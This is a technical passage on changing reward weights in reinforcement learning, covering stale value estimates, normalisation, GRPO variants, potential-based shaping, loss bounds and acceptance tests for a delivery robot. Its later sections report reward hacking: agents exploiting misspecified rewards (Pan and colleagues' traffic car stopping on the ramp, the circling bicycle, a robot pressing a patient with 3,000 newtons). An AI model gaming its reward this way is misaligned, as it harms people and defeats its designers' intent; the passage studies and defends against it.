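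If the algorithm subtracts this prediction from the full return, the error is the same for every action in a state, so it makes learning noisier without favouring any action on average. But many algorithms also use the estimate to evaluate the state that an action leads to. The old estimate is 3.2 too high for the market and only 1.2 too high for the side streets, so training may at first reinforce driving into the market. The developer can hold the policy fixed until the estimate has adjusted to the new weights. If the agent keeps a separate value for each reward component and applies the weights afterwards, putting in the new weights immediately corrects the estimate for the old policy.

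Stored experience is also left over from the old weights. Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose a step gained one metre and included one close pass. At a close-pass weight of 5, the buffer stored a reward of 1 − 5 = −4. At a new weight of 10, the same step would earn −9, but the buffer still holds −4. If the buffer holds a million old steps and 10,000 new ones, and close passes are equally common in both, the average penalty per close pass in the training data is about 5.05, barely above the old weight.

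*PEBBLE* (2021) learns its reward from people's comparisons of short video clips, so the reward keeps changing. After each change, it recalculates every reward in the buffer. Recalculating significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over ten runs. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a simulated walker, which did worse when some of its stored rewards stayed at zero. A developer who edits the weights once changes the reward less often than these methods do, so the benefit might be smaller, but recalculating takes little compute. If the buffer stores each term separately, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' work, the developer only has to add the terms again with the new weights. If it stores only totals, the developer has to recompute the terms from the states and actions or discard the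 old data.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used alternative, mostly avoids this problem because it learns from recent experience. *B-Pref* (2021) describes PPO as more robust than SAC to changing rewards for this reason, although SAC needs less experience.

Normalisation statistics can also become outdated. *PEBBLE* divides an exploration bonus by a running estimate of the bonus's standard deviation, and a developer's code may do the same with the whole reward. If an edit raises the reward's standard deviation from 2 to 4 without changing its mean, an estimate that covers the whole history starts at 2, reaches about 3.2 after as many new steps as old ones, and only slowly approaches 4. As the estimate rises, every effective weight shrinks, even though the developer makes no further edits. Restarting the statistics avoids most of this drift, but the value estimate must then adjust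 to the new scale.

The trained robot may also explore too little. For a choice between two options, a standard policy-gradient method changes its preference in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference in return, where p is the probability of the rarer option. If the trained robot takes the side streets on one shift in 1,000, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a robot that takes them half the time. The trained robot therefore learns about 250 times more slowly from the same difference in return. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) warns that trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy, may not explore enough when the reward changes during training. A developer can temporarily add more random actions or start some shifts in the side streets.

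### When the training code cancels or distorts a weight

Even with no leftovers, the training code may change what a weight does. Dividing the total reward by its standard deviation removes its overall scale, so doubling every weight has no effect. The ratios between terms survive. But if the code normalises each term separately after applying its weight, the weight disappears completely:

(wrᵢ − mean(wrᵢ)) / std(wrᵢ) = (rᵢ − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ).

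*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) points out that standard PPO libraries normalise advantages within each batch, and that doing this separately for each reward term would erase the terms' relative scale. A developer could then change a term's weight w from 1 to 100 and get exactly the same training run. The paper's own method centres each term's advantage and then divides all of them by one shared number, which preserves their relative scale.

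Applying the weights after normalisation also keeps them effective, but it changes their meaning. A weight then sets the importance of one standard deviation instead of one close pass or one watt-hour. Suppose close passes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 5, and energy has a standard deviation of 4 and a weight of 2. One close pass then counts for 5/0.5 = 10 points and one watt-hour for 2/4 = 0.5, so avoiding a close pass is worth 20 watt-hours. If the robot improves and the standard deviation of close passes falls to 0.1, avoiding one becomes worth 100 watt-hours. An operator who wanted it to be worth 10 watt-hours would get the wrong trade-off in both cases.

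Regularisation causes a different distortion. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, which rewards random choices, or a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. Let D(π) be such a penalty and β its coefficient. Multiplying all rewards by k gives

kJ(π) − βD(π) = k[J(π) − (β/k)D(π)],

so the best policy is the same as if the developer had divided the penalty coefficient by k. An entropy bonus works in the same way. Doubling every weight leaves the trade-offs between terms alone but makes the agent less random, or lets it move further from the reference.

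For example, suppose the robot chooses once per shift between the market and the side streets, with an entropy coefficient of 0.1. Under the optimal policy, the odds of taking the side streets are e raised to the power of the difference in return (side streets minus market) divided by 0.1. At a near-miss weight of 1.3, the difference is 0.25, and the robot takes the side streets on 92% of shifts. At a weight of 1.1, it takes them on 8%, so the sudden switch at 1.2 becomes gradual. Doubling all the rewards raises the 92% to 99%.

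A KL penalty towards the old policy can suppress almost all of an edit's effect on behaviour. If the old robot takes the side streets on 1% of shifts and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, the policy that best balances reward and penalty at the new weight of 1.3 takes them on only 11%. More training would not raise that share, so the developer has to lower the coefficient or choose a different reference policy.

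### Language models with several rewards

Much of the recent work on these distortions concerns language models trained with GRPO, which calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average total reward from the answer's own total and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues show that the division can erase differences in total reward. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer earns both, the advantages are the same, so it gets no more reinforcement than if it had earned only one.

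Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and then adds them. A final normalisation across the whole batch keeps the overall scale steady. Before that last step, an answer that earns both rewards gets +1.41 and one that earns a single reward gets +0.71.

GDPO does not preserve every difference between answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers, two of which earn only the first reward while the third earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they write that GDPO would not. Each answer's two normalised rewards are non-zero, but they are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they still cancel when added.

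In a test on using software tools, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, over five runs. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave accuracy similar to GRPO's but no correctly formatted answers.

In the mathematics tests with a length reward, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons (three models on five benchmarks). Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so its advantage was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss of accuracy while cutting overlong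 answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

Normalising each reward separately also makes its influence depend on how often the model earns it. In a group of 16 answers, if half earn a reward worth 0 or 1, the normalised gap between success and failure is about 2. If 15 earn it, the gap is about 4, and if all 16 do, the reward has no effect on that group. The same weight can therefore count for twice as much once the model earns the reward almost every time. *SAW* (2026) shows that rewards reach this stage at different times. In a tool-use task with equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. The paper proposes adjusting the weights by stage of training.

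Correlations between rewards also affect the size of the advantage. *CorrGRPO* (2026) starts from the fact that the variance of a sum includes the covariances of its parts. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 1.90 when their correlation is 0.8 and 0.63 when it is −0.8. A total the same amount above average therefore produces an advantage three times as large in the second case. *CorrGRPO* changes the divisor but not the weighted sum being divided, so the relative weights stay as the developer set them.

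These methods make the effect of changing weights only somewhat more predictable, since modest cuts to the length weight had little effect under either GDPO or GRPO. But after Liu and colleagues changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it, cutting its weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

### What frequent weight changes did to a satellite scheduler

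Li's satellite study suggests more generally that changing weights during training may do more harm than having the wrong ones. In its simulator, a PPO agent divides bandwidth among 19 radio beams. The agent's reward has five weighted terms (data rate, outages, switching, queue overflow and fairness), and a separate program adjusts the weights as demand changes.

This program was tested on patterns of demand it had not seen. Nearly constant weights gave a data rate of 342.1 megabits per second (Mbps), while weights tuned to each pattern and changed dynamically gave 103.3 ± 96.8 Mbps. Li attributes the gap to PPO's value estimate, which becomes accurate only when the reward is steady. The dynamic weights changed about every 198 steps, so the estimate was always out of date.

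The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the two versions also used very different weights. In the nearly constant version, the switching weight stayed between 0.004 and 0.042, while the dynamic version set it to 0.96 for one demand pattern. A penalty that large might have lowered the data rate even if the weight had stayed constant. Training an agent with the switching weight fixed at 0.96 would have separated the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

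Other results in the paper fit the explanation poorly. When Li limited the changes to one per 1,000 steps and made them gradual, the rate fell to 34.7 Mbps, from 82.6 with unrestricted changes. If frequent changes were the main problem, this should have helped, although a gradual change also keeps the reward moving for longer. On familiar demand patterns, two programs that changed the weights four and five times reached 342.8 and 357.9 Mbps, while fixed weights reached 330.7. These differences are within the variation between runs, but they show no harm from a few changes. A fine-tuned language model that set the weights did much worse with only a few more changes, reaching 192.4 Mbps with seven on familiar patterns and 45.3 with nine or ten on new ones. Li blames this on weights that swung between extremes, so the number of changes may matter less than their size.

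The evidence is also thin, and it comes from one author and one simulator. Li gives no spread for the 342.1 figure and mentions eight random seeds only for the dynamic version, while most of the other comparisons use three seeds.

The tuned weights came from Li's short runs, which tested 20% changes and lasted 50,000 steps each, a tenth of a full run. Raising the switching weight by 20% increased the data rate by 157 Mbps for one demand pattern and 130 Mbps for another. For a third, changing the data-rate weight helped most, adding 35 Mbps. The paper reports only the largest gain for each pattern over three rounds of probing. If each round covered all five weights, that is the best of 15 results. If the changes had no real effect and the standard deviation between runs was 90 Mbps, the best of 15 would still show an average gain of about 156 Mbps. The switching weight gave the largest gain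 for two of the three patterns, which is some evidence of a real effect, but measuring it would require repeated runs with unchanged weights. The long runs with probe-based weights did badly, either because the constant changes spoiled good weights or because the weights chosen from the short probes were poor.

The study gives little reason to avoid continuing from the old policy after a single deliberate edit. Four or five changes did no visible damage on familiar demand patterns. The language model failed with seven to ten changes, but its weights kept swinging between extremes, which a single lasting edit would not cause. MacGlashan and colleagues improved early learning by steadily raising the penalty for falling during training. Their value estimates kept the weights separate, so changing a weight did not alter what each component had to predict. A developer with an ordinary value estimate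 should change the weight once and keep it fixed long enough for the estimate and the policy to settle.

Li also describes a simpler mistake that a developer can check for before training. The simulator already subtracted its penalty terms, so negative weights turned the penalties into rewards. Data rates fell below 50 Mbps, and Li found the error only after four rounds of experiments.

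## Guarantees that a change of weights removes

Much of what was true of a robot may no longer be true after the developer trains it on new weights. A few edits to the reward are exceptions, because they provably leave the best policy unchanged.

### Edits that leave the best policy unchanged

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number keeps the ranking of policies the same. Adding a fixed number c to every reward also keeps the ranking if the task never ends, because every policy gains the same total, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But if the task can end, a positive c adds more to policies with longer episodes, which can change the ranking. For example, a robot that earned an extra 0.5 per second might get a higher total by taking longer to finish.

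The other safe edit adds a shaping reward of a particular form, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It uses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the delivery robot's potential is minus its distance to the address in metres, and γ is 0.99. From 100 metres away, driving one metre closer earns 0.99 × (−99) + 100 = 1.99. Standing still earns 1, and driving one metre back earns 0.01. All three rewards are positive, yet the robot can't gain anything by collecting them. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over n steps:

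[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends only on where the robot starts, which no policy can change. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) adds, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

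### When an episode ends

If an episode ends after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the shaped return and depends on where the robot stopped. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step from the start. The first earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The start has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the shaped return is 990 for the first goal and 109.9 for the second, so the agent chooses the first goal even though it earns nothing. Setting the potential to zero at both goals restores the original returns of 0 and 100.

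This condition is easy to miss. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that developers very often split training into episodes of limited length, which can end in a state with any potential. If the robot runs out of time 50 metres from the address, the code has to treat the final potential as zero. The last step then earns a shaping reward of 50, which looks like a reward for giving up but only cancels what the robot gained or lost from shaping earlier.

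In an accurate explanation, a potential-based term is also never the reason for choosing one action over another. The telescoping sum is the same whichever action the robot takes first, so the term's exact component value is −Φ(s) for every action and cancels when the developer compares two actions. The shaping rewards that dominated the explanations in Lunar Lander must therefore have violated one of the theorem's conditions, or the agents had learned inaccurate component values.

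### The bicycle that rode in circles

Other kinds of shaping can change the best policy completely. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage that Klassen quotes, they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on part of each circle.

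Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a line. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, the final move to the goal earns 100, and there is no discount. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, going forward and then back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Repeating this before finishing always increases the bicycle's total reward, so it has no incentive to finish.

Klassen's repair gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns an extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did without shaping.

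A smaller weight would also stop the looping here. If the developer multiplies the original bonus by k, each loop gives a net reward of 3k − 2, which is negative when k is below 2/3. But that limit depends on the penalty for each move. If the penalty were 0.5 instead of 1, the net reward would be positive whenever k is above 1/3, so a weight of 0.5 would no longer prevent looping. The potential-based version never gives looping a positive net reward, whatever its weight.

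Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a common description of this result. A loop can contain steps with positive shaping rewards, as the robot's did when it stood still, but the telescoping sum prevents a policy from raising its total shaped return by looping.

### Which weights the developer can change freely

Multiplying a potential-based reward by k gives γkΦ(s′) − kΦ(s), which is also potential-based, with potential kΦ. The developer can therefore set the reward's weight to any value, including zero, without changing the best policy.

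The weight still affects how quickly the agent learns. With a shaping weight of k and a potential Φ, the best return from state s becomes V*(s) − kΦ(s), where V*(s) is the best return without shaping. Klassen notes that if the potential equals V*, the agent has only zeros to learn. This is true at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 2 the values are −V*(s), which are as large in magnitude as they were without shaping.

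The developer should change the weight only between episodes. If it changes during one, the potentials no longer cancel, and what remains depends on where the robot was when the weight changed. Bahrpeyma gives a form of F that stays valid when the potential changes during training. It uses the new potential for the state the agent enters and the old one for the state it leaves, so it differs from multiplying F by a new weight. If training continues from the old agent, the developer can also correct its stored values by adding (k − k′)Φ(s) to each one, where k is the old weight and k′ the new one.

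Converting an existing shaping reward into potential-based form takes care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a published method for converting arbitrary rewards can itself change the optimal policy. The delivery robot's progress term, metres gained towards the address, equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is minus the distance to the address. It lacks only the factor γ on Φ(s′), but without that factor it is not potential-based unless there is no discount (γ = 1).

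Conversely, Ng and colleagues also prove that a developer who knows nothing more about the environment can rely only on potential-based shaping and positive scaling to preserve the best policy. Any other reweighting, such as raising the delivery robot's near-miss weight from 0.5 to 1.1, may change it. The robot kept its route only because no other available route scored better under the new weight.

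### What the developer has to establish again

After any other change of weights, the developer can't assume that the following still hold:

- Optimality and convergence. The old policy may not be the best one for the new reward. The convergence theorem for drQ applies to each set of weights separately, so the old run doesn't show that the new one has converged.
- Earlier safety tests. If the old robot passed 500 braking tests on the flat market square, they reveal little about how the new one brakes on a steep side street.
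- Limits that the old policy happened to respect. The old robot may never have passed a school at closing time, simply because its route went through the market. If no reward term discourages this, the new robot may do it every day.
- The explanation that led to the edit. A different term may drive the new policy.
- Comparisons of scores. The robot scored 8 at a near-miss weight of 0.5 and 5.05 at 1.3, but it did not get worse. With the new weight, the old policy would score only 4.8.

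The developer can compare two versions fairly by scoring both with the same weights, using the recorded totals for each reward term. Protections outside the policy, such as a speed limiter in the motor controller, stay in place whatever the weights are.

### How much a wrong weight can lose

One useful guarantee still holds after the weights change. If the reward has the right terms, a small error in the weights can cause only a small loss, measured with the intended weights.

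To derive it, let F(π) now stand for the list of policy π's term totals, and let w·F(π) be their weighted sum. Write w* for the intended weights and π* for the best policy under them. The developer uses weights w and obtains π_w, the best policy under w. The loss is

L = w*·F(π*) − w*·F(π_w).

Because π_w is the best policy under w,

0 ≤ w·F(π_w) − w·F(π*).

Adding the two lines gives

L ≤ (w* − w)·[F(π*) − F(π_w)].

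The loss is therefore at most the error in each weight times the difference in that term's total, summed over the terms. If training ends ε short of the best return under w, the bound grows by ε.

Suppose the operator's intended near-miss weight is 1.5, but the developer uses 1.1. The robot learns policy A (10 deliveries and 4 near-misses), but the operator wanted B (7 deliveries and 1.5 near-misses). At the intended weight, B scores 4.75 and A scores 4, so the loss is 0.75. The delivery weight is correct, so only near-misses contribute to the bound. Each near-miss counts as −1, so the bound is (1.5 − 1.1) × (−1.5 + 4) = 1.0. The bound exceeds the loss by 0.25, which is the margin by which A beats B at a weight of 1.1.

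The developer rarely knows the intended weight or the intended policy, but can still get a looser bound on the loss. If the near-miss weight is too low, the worst case is that the intended policy has no near-misses. The loss is then at most the error in the weight times the trained robot's number of near-misses. If the operator is sure the right weight is at most 2, the bound is (2 − 1.1) × 4 = 3.6 deliveries per shift. The actual loss at a weight of 2 would be 2 deliveries per shift.

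The guarantee also holds near a weight of 1.2, where behaviour changes suddenly. If the intended weight is 1.21 and the actual weight is 1.19, the robot learns A instead of B, but the loss is only 0.025 because the two policies score almost the same there. However, the bound applies to the weighted sum, not to each term. The robot still has 2.5 more near-misses per shift, so an operator who has promised the town a maximum number of near-misses cannot rely on the bound to keep that promise.

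A partial correction is also safe under the same conditions. Suppose the developer moves every weight the same fraction of the way towards its intended value, giving weights w′ and a best policy π′. As the penalty on near-misses rose, their number could not increase. The same argument applies along the line from w to w*, giving (w* − w′)·[F(π′) − F(π_w)] ≥ 0. Since π′ is the best policy under w′, w′·[F(π′) − F(π_w)] ≥ 0 as well. Adding the two gives

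w*·F(π′) ≥ w*·F(π_w).

The new policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old one by the intended weights only if the developer moves all the wrong weights together. Correcting only one of them can make the result worse.

### Why a missing term breaks the guarantee

Suppose robots on the side streets wake residents, who make three complaints per shift, while robots in the market cause none. The operator would give up two deliveries to avoid one complaint, but the reward has no term for complaints. The last column of the table includes complaints.

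| Policy | Deliveries | Near-misses | Complaints | Reward at w = 1.5 | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: market, full speed | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B: side streets | 7 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.75 | −1.25 |
| D: market, slowly | 8 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The near-miss weight is now exactly right, so a bound calculated from the reward's own terms is zero. But the robot learns B, which scores 5.5 less than D on the intended objective. With the wrong weight of 1.1, it would have learned A and lost only 0.25, so correcting the one visible weight made the robot much worse.

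The inequality still holds if the list of terms includes complaints, with an intended weight of 2 and an actual weight of 0. But the developer has no record of complaints with which to calculate the bound. The reward also doesn't discourage complaints, so training can increase them as far as conditions on the streets allow. A badly measured term causes the same problem, because the bound covers only the near-misses that the robot records.

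*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more general result that optimising a reward that covers only some of the features that matter can drive the true return arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each feature adds less value as it increases, and that further improving one feature requires larger and larger sacrifices in the others.

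### The search for a completely safe weight

A developer might hope to find a weight that is wrong but harmless, so that any improvement in the written reward is at least no worse for the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues define this property precisely. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The rewards are unhackable if J₁ and J₂ never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may rank two policies equal where the other ranks one higher.

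Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and decides for each room whether to clean it. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the written reward gives 1 for each. The weights are wrong, but the rewards are unhackable, because any two rooms are truly worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is truly worth 3, the written reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are together worth only 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

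This robot never acts at random, but Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policies include every stochastic policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping meet this condition because they preserve the whole ranking. Even a small error in a weight violates the condition if it changes how any two policies rank.

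Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Slightly adjusting a stochastic policy's action probabilities can produce such a change.

In the delivery robot example, again leaving complaints aside, suppose the intended near-miss weight is 1.5 and the actual weight is 1.4. Both weights rank the four policies in the same order: B, D, A, parked. A robot that follows D on 96% of shifts and stays parked on the rest averages 7.68 deliveries and 2.4 near-misses. Policy A scores higher than this robot at a weight of 1.4 (4.40 to 4.32) but lower at 1.5 (4.00 to 4.08). A developer who replaced the robot with A would therefore raise the reward but lower the intended score.

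Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem holds even when restricted to good policies, meaning the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return. It also holds for policies that nearly always take the same action in each state but keep some randomness.

Finite sets of policies are the exception. For any reward and any finite set whose policies don't all behave alike, Skalse and colleagues prove that a second reward exists that ranks the policies differently, reverses no preference and does not rank them all equal. They find it by changing the first reward gradually until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. For the four delivery policies and an intended weight of 1.5, any weight from 1.33 to 2.5 is unhackable. A ties with D at 1.33 and with staying parked at 2.5.

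The set of all deterministic policies is finite too, but a robot with 10,000 states and five actions has 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. More policies mean more pairs whose ranking could reverse, so the safe range may be tiny. A developer can realistically check a short list, such as five saved versions of the robot, but that check doesn't cover versions that training has yet to produce.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a reversal of any size, however unlikely training is to produce it. They suggest ignoring reversals below some tolerance, and the loss bound gives the tolerance that a given weight needs. Its derivation works for any two policies when the second scores at least as well as the first on the written reward. If the near-miss weight is 1.4 instead of 1.5 and no policy has more than 4 near-misses per shift, switching from the first policy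 to the second can lower the intended score by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. An operator who can accept that loss can treat 1.4 as safe enough, provided that the reward has all the right terms.

A hackable reward also does not always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards caused reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a trained policy before using it. They list constrained training among the alternatives.

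*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is easier to apply to a particular edit. The definition starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the written and true rewards are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if training on the written reward produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. A developer who has changed a weight could use the old robot as the base. With an intended weight of 1.5, replacing D with A would count as reward hacking, because the score falls from 4.25 to 4. Replacing a parked robot with A would not, because the score rises, even though B would score higher still.

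## Testing the changed agent and limiting repeated edits

A retrained robot will usually score well on its new reward, because training aimed at it. The score doesn't show whether the robot behaves better in the street or has become worse at something nobody was monitoring. Changing the weights also makes the old robot's safety tests obsolete, so the developer needs a new acceptance test and should set its conditions before training starts.

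### An acceptance test

Suppose the developer raises the delivery robot's near-miss weight from 1 to 2, which should move the robot from the market to the side streets. Before testing the change, the developer writes down that near-misses should fall from 4 per shift to about 1.5, and deliveries from 10 to about 7. The developer and the operator also agree on the limits beyond which they will reject the changed robot. If they set these limits after seeing the results, they may talk themselves into accepting whatever they find.

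The table gives made-up results, with each retrained column averaged over five training runs.

| Measure, per shift | Limit agreed beforehand | Old robot | Retrained, weight 1 | Retrained, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses, from the robot's sensors | At most 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Deliveries | At least 6.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| Near-misses, counted on video | At most 2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
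| Complaints from residents | At most 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The first two rows give the totals for the reward terms before weighting, and the new robot passes on both. The other two rows measure outcomes outside the reward. The robot fails on the video measure because its sensors detect only half of the near-misses in the side streets, perhaps because parked cars block the view. Real near-misses fell by less than a third, so the developer should repair the sensors before changing the weight again.

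The robot retrained at weight 1 is a control that gets the same extra training as the edited robot but keeps the old weights. Here it hardly differs from the old robot, so the new weight accounts for nearly all of the change. If the control had dropped to 2.5 near-misses, the new weight would account for only 1 of the 2.5 near-misses the edited robot avoided.

Each training run should use a different random seed, the number that determines the run's random choices. If the new weight had no effect, the edited robot would still have about a 3% chance of having fewer near-misses than its control in all five pairs of runs. With three pairs, the chance would be 12.5%.

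Testing the same trained agent more times can't replace training more agents. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested rewards for Lunar Lander by training agents on five seeds, taking five saved versions from each run and flying each version five times. They counted a flight as a success if the spacecraft touched down with at least one leg on the pad, regardless of its reward. The 125 flights per reward came from only five training runs, so one lucky run could produce 25 successes. The developer should also check the worst run, since the operator will use one trained robot rather than an average of five.

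The test also needs to include situations that the developer did not have in mind when choosing the weights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a reward checked against particular training scenarios can misdirect the agent in new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) simulated a designer who revises a driving reward over several rounds. Their method for choosing the next test environment led to better rewards than choosing at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a fairly empty road where the autonomous car crashed with only two other vehicles present. The delivery robot's tests should therefore include quiet streets as well as crowded ones.

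Finally, the developer needs a record detailed enough to restore the earlier agent. Knox and colleagues found that only one of ten driving papers fully described its reward function, discount, time step and conditions for ending an episode, and they had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. The developer should record all of these, along with the weights, algorithm settings, seeds, predictions and test results. The developer should also save the old policy, because retraining on the old weights may produce a different one.

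### Why an explanation chart is a poor measure of success

The old explanation describes a policy that the robot no longer follows, so the developer should generate a new one. However, judging the edit by how the explanation's chart has changed can be misleading. One common kind of chart shows each term's share of the absolute weighted reward, which is the size of its contribution divided by the total size of all contributions. For the robot with two reward terms, the shares are as follows.

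| Near-miss weight | Near-misses per shift | Contribution of deliveries | Contribution of near-misses | Near-miss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | −2 | 17% |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | −4 | 29% |
| 1.1 | 4 | 10 | −4.4 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7 | −3 | 30% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 cuts near-misses by 62.5%, but their share only moves from 29% to 30%. The larger weight offsets most of the fall in near-misses, and the contribution of deliveries also shrinks. A developer who looked only at the chart would think the edit had done nothing. By contrast, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1.1 almost doubles the share, although the robot drives exactly as before.

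Aiming for a particular share can make the robot worse. Suppose the developer wants near-misses to make up 20% of the chart. The robot takes the side streets only at weights of 1.2 or more, and at those weights the near-miss share is always above 20%. The only weight that gives 20% is 0.625, at which the robot drives through the market and has 4 near-misses per shift.

The new explanation is still useful for checking that the behaviour changed for the expected reason. At a weight of 2, avoiding 2.5 near-misses gains 5 points and giving up 3 deliveries loses 3, so the explanation should show near-misses as the main reason for choosing the side streets. If the full reward also has an energy term and the explanation shows energy as the main reason instead, the improvement may disappear in a district where the side streets are steeper.

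### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

A reward that passes today may fail once the developer trains for longer or uses a larger network. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine deliberately faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward, scored them on a separate true reward, and sorted the faults into three types:

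- Misweighting: the reward covers the right outcomes but gives them the wrong relative importance. One traffic reward penalised lane changes too lightly.
- Ontological error: the reward uses a different quantity to represent the same idea. Another traffic reward used average speed in place of commuting time.
- Scope error: the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. A third traffic reward monitored speed only near the point where cars merge.

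If the delivery robot's sensors work well in the market but badly in the side streets, the reward has a scope error. Raising the near-miss weight may then send the robot into the side streets, where it records a smaller share of its near-misses.

Pan and colleagues enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those the fall was abrupt. In the traffic simulation with the average-speed reward, smaller networks let the autonomous car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the stuck car increased the average commuting time. Tests of the smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

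A strong correlation between the written and true rewards did not prevent reward hacking either. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the agent hacked the reward.

Only one of the four misweightings, too light a penalty on lane changes, caused a failure as the networks grew. The others were not necessarily safe, as a Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement shows. It passed the network-size test, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. Because the researchers chose the faults, these counts don't show how common such failures are in practice.

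More recently, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used preferences between pairs of trajectories to repair faulty rewards in three of the same simulations, then trained new agents on the repaired rewards. These rewards worked reliably with new seeds. With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the glucose task. An acceptance test should therefore include at least one run longer than the planned training.

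Evidence about today's stronger language models is less direct. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised rewards for simulated robots, and two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots. In one set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In an assistive task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, and the raters' judgements of success in the assistive tasks had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark scores, so video alone would be a poor acceptance test for a robot that touches people.

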